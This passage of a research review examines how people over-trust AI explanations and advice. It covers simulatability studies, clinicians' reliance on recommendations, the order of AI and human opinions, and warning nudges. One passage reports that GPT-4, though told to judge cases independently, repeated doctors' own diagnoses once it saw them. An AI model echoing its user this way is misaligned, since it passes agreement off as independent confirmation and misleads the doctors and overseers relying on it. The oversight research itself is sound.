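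People may not notice when they have failed to learn. In the news study, 18 of the 67 participants were sceptical of the chatbot at first but later said it was teaching them. Among the people who chose exercises with AI help, how competent they felt did not correlate with how much they had learned.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) studied 85 people, mostly students, who each used a chatbot to understand an academic concept and to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. One group had a standard chatbot that gave full answers. In the other groups, the chatbot asked people to explain its answer back in their own words, offered counterarguments and common misconceptions, or gave hints step by step.

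After the concept task, users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5, but a researcher gave their written answers an average of 1.90 out of 3. People who had to explain the concept back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. On the harder puzzle, users of the standard chatbot averaged 1.40 out of 4. People who received hints did significantly better, with a large effect.

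The puzzle result is stronger than the concept task result. Scores on the concept task did not differ significantly between the four groups, so it is uncertain whether explaining back improved understanding. Eleftheriou and colleagues also say the counterarguments significantly improved scores, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.080 on the puzzle).

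Besides conversing in a different style, the three alternative chatbots gave shorter answers and offered summaries and quizzes. Their users also seem to have spent longer on the tasks, judging by the direction of the reported statistics, although the researchers describe the explain-back group as faster. Participants took no unaided pre-test and were assessed straight after each task. The study therefore shows how well people understood something they had just discussed. Carro and colleagues attempted to show more than this when they asked some participants a related question after a debate.

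Overseers have to decide when they have checked enough, and an unjustified feeling of understanding can lead them to stop too early. A rater who feels sure after reading a fluent explanation has little reason to open the source.

### Predicting what the AI will do

Independent understanding also includes understanding the AI itself. Researchers use the term "simulatability" for how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. Hong and Roth (2026) tested it with 28 people and GPT-4 in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*

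Participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car. They then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a sports car, first without and then with its explanation of the original answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, and their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%.

| How the follow-up differed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
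|---|---|---|
| Changed a quantity, such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Added background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Reversed an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Variation written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Variation written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Variation written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |

With 100 questions of each type, the overall gain is about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be due to chance. Hong and Roth nonetheless say the explanations consistently improved people's accuracy. When a follow-up reversed an assumption, people did worse than a coin toss with or without the explanation. The rise in confidence is much clearer, though it may be partly because people saw the same question twice.

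Participants' comments show how an explanation could help or mislead them. One explanation mentioned a national programme that provides free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and a participant used that rule to predict the next answer. Another explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

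Explanations improved AI judges' predictions far more than people's, raising a weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also reports that models' explanations of their own answers help to predict their behaviour, whether the model expresses high, medium or low confidence. These gains suggest that the explanations contain useful information, but they don't show that people can use it. Hong and Roth's AI judge matched the human predictions only about 60% of the time, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that AI predictors can bypass the explanation.

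People who can predict an AI's answer also may not know whether it is right. A rater could correctly predict that a chatbot will call the Curie sentence true and still agree with it. To learn where an AI goes wrong, people need to find out afterwards which of its answers were mistaken. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis, looks for conditions that favour complementarity. Among experiments with explanations, results were 0.60 standard deviations better in those that told people the outcomes, though the uncertainty interval reached down to zero. Without explanations, this feedback made no clear difference.

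This comparison is between different experiments, so feedback may not be the cause. Marusich and colleagues' participants learned the outcome of every case, and explanations did not make them more accurate. But the meta-analysis also cites a survey in which only six of 124 studies gave any feedback on outcomes, so most experiments have given people little chance to learn when to believe an AI's explanations. Raters rarely get that chance at work either, because the right answer is usually what the company is paying them to find. The company could still mix in some items with known answers and show raters the results.

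## Studies of professionals and of systems in use

Most participants in the experiments so far were crowd workers or students with little at stake. Professionals usually know more about the task, have less time for it and must answer for the outcome. Their knowledge could help them catch an AI's errors, but it could also lead them to dismiss good advice.

### Decisions made before the advice arrives

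In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested AI support for treating severely injured children. Thirty-five clinicians from six American hospital systems worked through 12 simulated emergencies based on real patients and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. A voice-over described each child for about a minute and a half, and the clinicians then had another 30 seconds to finish.

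In three cases they had no AI help. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voice-over mentioned them and highlighted abnormal ones. In the other six, the display also showed risk estimates and recommendations once the voice-over ended. The AI was simulated, and a quarter of its recommendations were wrong.

Clinicians were right significantly more often with information and recommendations than with no AI, by roughly 64% to 56%. Accuracy with information alone did not differ significantly from either, so the trial doesn't establish that recommendations add anything to the information. Many clinicians had also made up their minds before a recommendation appeared:

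| What the clinician did | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Finished the case before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Kept a right answer | 88 | 29 |
| Kept a wrong answer | 51 | 26 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 15 | 1 |
| Gave a right first answer afterwards | 29 | 6 |
| Switched to a wrong answer, or gave a wrong first answer afterwards | 18 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 2 | 1 |
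| Total decisions | 306 | 102 |

Two of the eight in the second column were switches. The paper reports 15 switches among the 18 in the first column, but that count is doubtful because its breakdown falls three short of the total.

Clinicians usually kept their first answer when the AI's recommendation contradicted it, whether or not that answer was right. They switched to the right answer in only 15 of the 66 cases where they had a wrong answer and then saw a correct recommendation, a relative AI reliance of 23%. They kept their answer in 29 of the 31 cases where it was right and the recommendation was wrong, a relative self-reliance of 94%.

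Changed answers therefore explain little of the improvement. They added at most 14 right answers over 408 decisions, or about three of the eight percentage points gained. The answers that clinicians settled on during the voice-over were already right 64% of the time in cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in cases with information alone, although the displays were the same up to that point. Chance or easier cases may account for much of that gap.

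Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, and 12 ignored them. Some worried about the legal consequences of overriding the AI. The clinicians had fewer concerns about the information display, which one called "pretty objective", although a few feared it could be incomplete or misleading.

### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

An AI can finish assessing an X-ray before the doctor starts, whereas in an emergency both have to wait for information. With X-rays, a hospital can therefore choose whether doctors see the AI's assessment from the start or only after recording their own findings. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's assessment with the image, and eight recorded their own findings first.

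When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its assessment from the start marked the finding as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. On findings that experts tend to agree about, seeing the assessment from the start was associated with higher accuracy when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and lower accuracy when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Answering first seems to have made radiologists less influenced by the AI in general. Those who did so changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing its assessment, or about 5% of the answers that had differed from it. They took no longer than the other group.

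Overall accuracy was 91% when radiologists saw the AI's output at once and 90% when they gave their own answer first. These scores mean little because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked every finding absent would have scored 93%.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, made a similar comparison using a language model in December 2024 and January 2025. Seventy American doctors had an hour for up to six written cases. For each case they listed possible diagnoses with evidence for and against, then gave a final diagnosis and next steps. Twenty-seven doctors saw a customised GPT-4's opinion before answering. The other 43 answered first, then gave GPT-4 the case and their answers. Both groups could also see a summary of where they and GPT-4 disagreed, with criticism of each diagnosis.

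Doctors who saw the AI's opinion before assessing the case themselves scored 85%, and those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, which was not a significant difference. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first doctors scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. The AI-second doctors had scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion, and some of their improvement could have come from taking a second look at the case. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, higher than either group, so neither order produced complementarity.

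The doctors who answered first were more willing to change their minds than the trauma clinicians or the radiologists. After they consulted GPT-4, their score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. They had more time, about 11 minutes per case, and GPT-4 criticised their reasoning. But Everett and colleagues did not measure how often doctors followed its right and wrong suggestions, so the trial can't show which order helped them tell the two apart.

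The study did reveal a problem with asking a chatbot for a second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of the AI-second cases, but in only 3% of the AI-first cases. The doctor's answers seem to have influenced GPT-4, even though it had instructions to analyse each case independently. A doctor could then mistake a repetition of their own diagnosis for confirmation. A safer design would have the AI record its opinion before it receives the doctor's.

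### What expertise changes

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, compared 47 trained tutors with 48 online workers who were not tutors. After a short lesson on effective praise, which acknowledges a student's effort and not just their ability, participants judged whether tutors' comments met the standard. GPT-4's verdict was right on 80% of the comments. Participants saw some comments with the verdict alone and others with written reasons as well:

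| What people saw | Group | Accepted right verdicts | Accepted wrong verdicts | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Tutors | 79.4% | 66.0% | 70.3% |
| Verdict | Non-tutors | 86.6% | 75.5% | 74.2% |
| Verdict and reasons | Tutors | 84.4% | 75.0% | 72.6% |
| Verdict and reasons | Non-tutors | 88.5% | 79.7% | 74.8% |

Written reasons significantly increased acceptance of both right and wrong verdicts but did not significantly change accuracy. They also added four or five seconds to judgements that had taken six or seven. Highlighting the relevant words in the comment had no significant effect on reliance.

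Tutors were more sceptical of the AI than non-tutors but hardly better at telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones. When shown only the verdict, tutors accepted right verdicts 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and non-tutors 11 points more often. When reasons were also shown, the gap was nine points in both groups. Since the AI was usually right, the tutors' scepticism made them less accurate overall.

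This is weak evidence about experts, because the tutors did no better than non-tutors at the task without AI (70% against 71%). Without AI, both groups also made mistakes on about half of the cases that the AI got wrong, so its verdicts caused only some of the errors that Chen and colleagues count as over-reliance.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience offered more, but still limited, protection against wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut accuracy from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

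People with less experience can also gain more from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not improve specialists' performance. Biased responses from the models greatly reduced the benefit, and having the models reason further did not restore it. Less experienced doctors, who need the most help, may therefore also be the least able to tell when that help is bad.

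### Reasons, options and warnings

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, compared explanation formats among 101 American radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans. Some had no AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. The last column covers only the cases on which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format:

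| What radiologists saw | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Gain over no AI, all cases | Accuracy on matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 77.6% |
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 89.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 2.5 points | 95.8% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 94.0% |

Across all cases, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did significantly better than every other group. They rejected most of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses, whereas those who saw a ranked list usually accepted its first option even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists notice errors, and suggest that a list of five can make people overlook other possibilities. Radiologists working on cases in their own speciality also did better with the reasoning than without AI.

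GPT-4's own accuracy explains at least some of this. It was right on 16 cases when it reasoned step by step, but on only 13 when judged by the first option in its list. On the matched cases, the list did as well as the reasoning. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured the reasoning, so the format may have helped too. Rates of accepting wrong diagnoses are harder to compare, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format.

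The ranked list is also a poor test of competing explanations. Its order may work like a recommendation, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, and it does not give the evidence against each diagnosis.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course could consult GPT-4o on six invented cases. Doctors offered advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than those offered error-free advice. No group worked without AI, so this gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice.

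Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning system in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, with serious errors planted in the recommendations for three of them. One group saw the recommendations alone. The other also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a numerical rating and a traffic light based on the average assessment of three different language models.

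The warnings raised diagnostic reasoning scores by 7.6 points (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The doctors may have examined doubtful recommendations more carefully, or they may have just trusted the traffic light. If they just trusted it, the extra models did the checking instead of the doctors, and a mistake that all the models shared could get a green light. A trial in which some of the traffic lights were wrong would help to distinguish these explanations.

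### What clinicians want from an AI

Researchers can also ask professionals what would help them. Sporsem and colleagues followed the development of an AI that estimates a baby's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Over 18 months, they interviewed the developers, attended their meetings and spent 73 hours observing clinicians at a Norwegian hospital. Three clinicians tried the system on nine babies and saw its estimates only after deciding on further treatment.

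When the developers asked the clinicians what explanations they would need, the clinicians couldn't say. The developers then showed them the AI's risk estimates without explanations. For the second baby, the AI estimated the risk at 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One asked to see what the model had detected in the video, to find out whether they were "thinking alike".

The developers had also watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying a ten-second clip. They built a graph of the estimated risk in each five-second stretch of video, so that clinicians could replay the parts that raised the estimate. For the third baby, a clinician found a clenched fist in one of these parts and judged that it was probably a coincidence. For the eighth baby, the AI estimated the risk at 76%, but the clinicians thought it was low. After watching the video again and doing a further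 assessment, they still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to monitor the child more closely.

Sporsem and colleagues see the graph as a form of Miller's evaluative AI because clinicians could compare its output with their own assessment. But the graph gave an overall estimate without setting out the evidence for and against it. They also warn that clinicians may imagine the AI reasons as they do. When the AI disagreed about the eighth baby, one clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?"

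Interviews can reveal why professionals trust or reject a system, and observation can reveal needs they have trouble describing, but neither can establish that a tool improves their judgement. Clinicians usually cannot diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence until a child is one or two, and the study does not report whether the AI or the clinicians were right about the eighth baby. Two of its authors also took part as informants, and their institutions may profit from the system.

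### Trials with real patients

NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports a large randomised trial of a generative AI tool among frontline clinicians. The tool improved the quality of their decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. Better decisions may take longer to affect patients' health, or may change outcomes in too few patients for the trial to detect a difference.

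*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another trial, which tested whether doctors were copying an AI. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but a doctor could accept an occasional wrong diagnosis without changing how their notes read overall. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* does report a sign of over-reliance, in simulated consultations where AI suggestions appeared while doctors were still gathering information.

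These trials with real patients compared having an AI tool with not having one. They did not compare partial or competing explanations with one-sided ones, or test over several months whether professionals became better or worse at judging cases alone. The studies of explanation formats and advice order used prepared cases, so mistakes harmed nobody. Most participants were clinicians, whose work differs in many ways from auditing an AI system or rating a chatbot's answers.

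A workplace trial comparing explanation formats would have to be large. If clinicians accepted 60% of an AI's wrong answers with one format and 50% with another, researchers would need nearly 400 wrong answers per format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, they would need nearly 8,000 cases per format, and someone would have to find out which answers were wrong.
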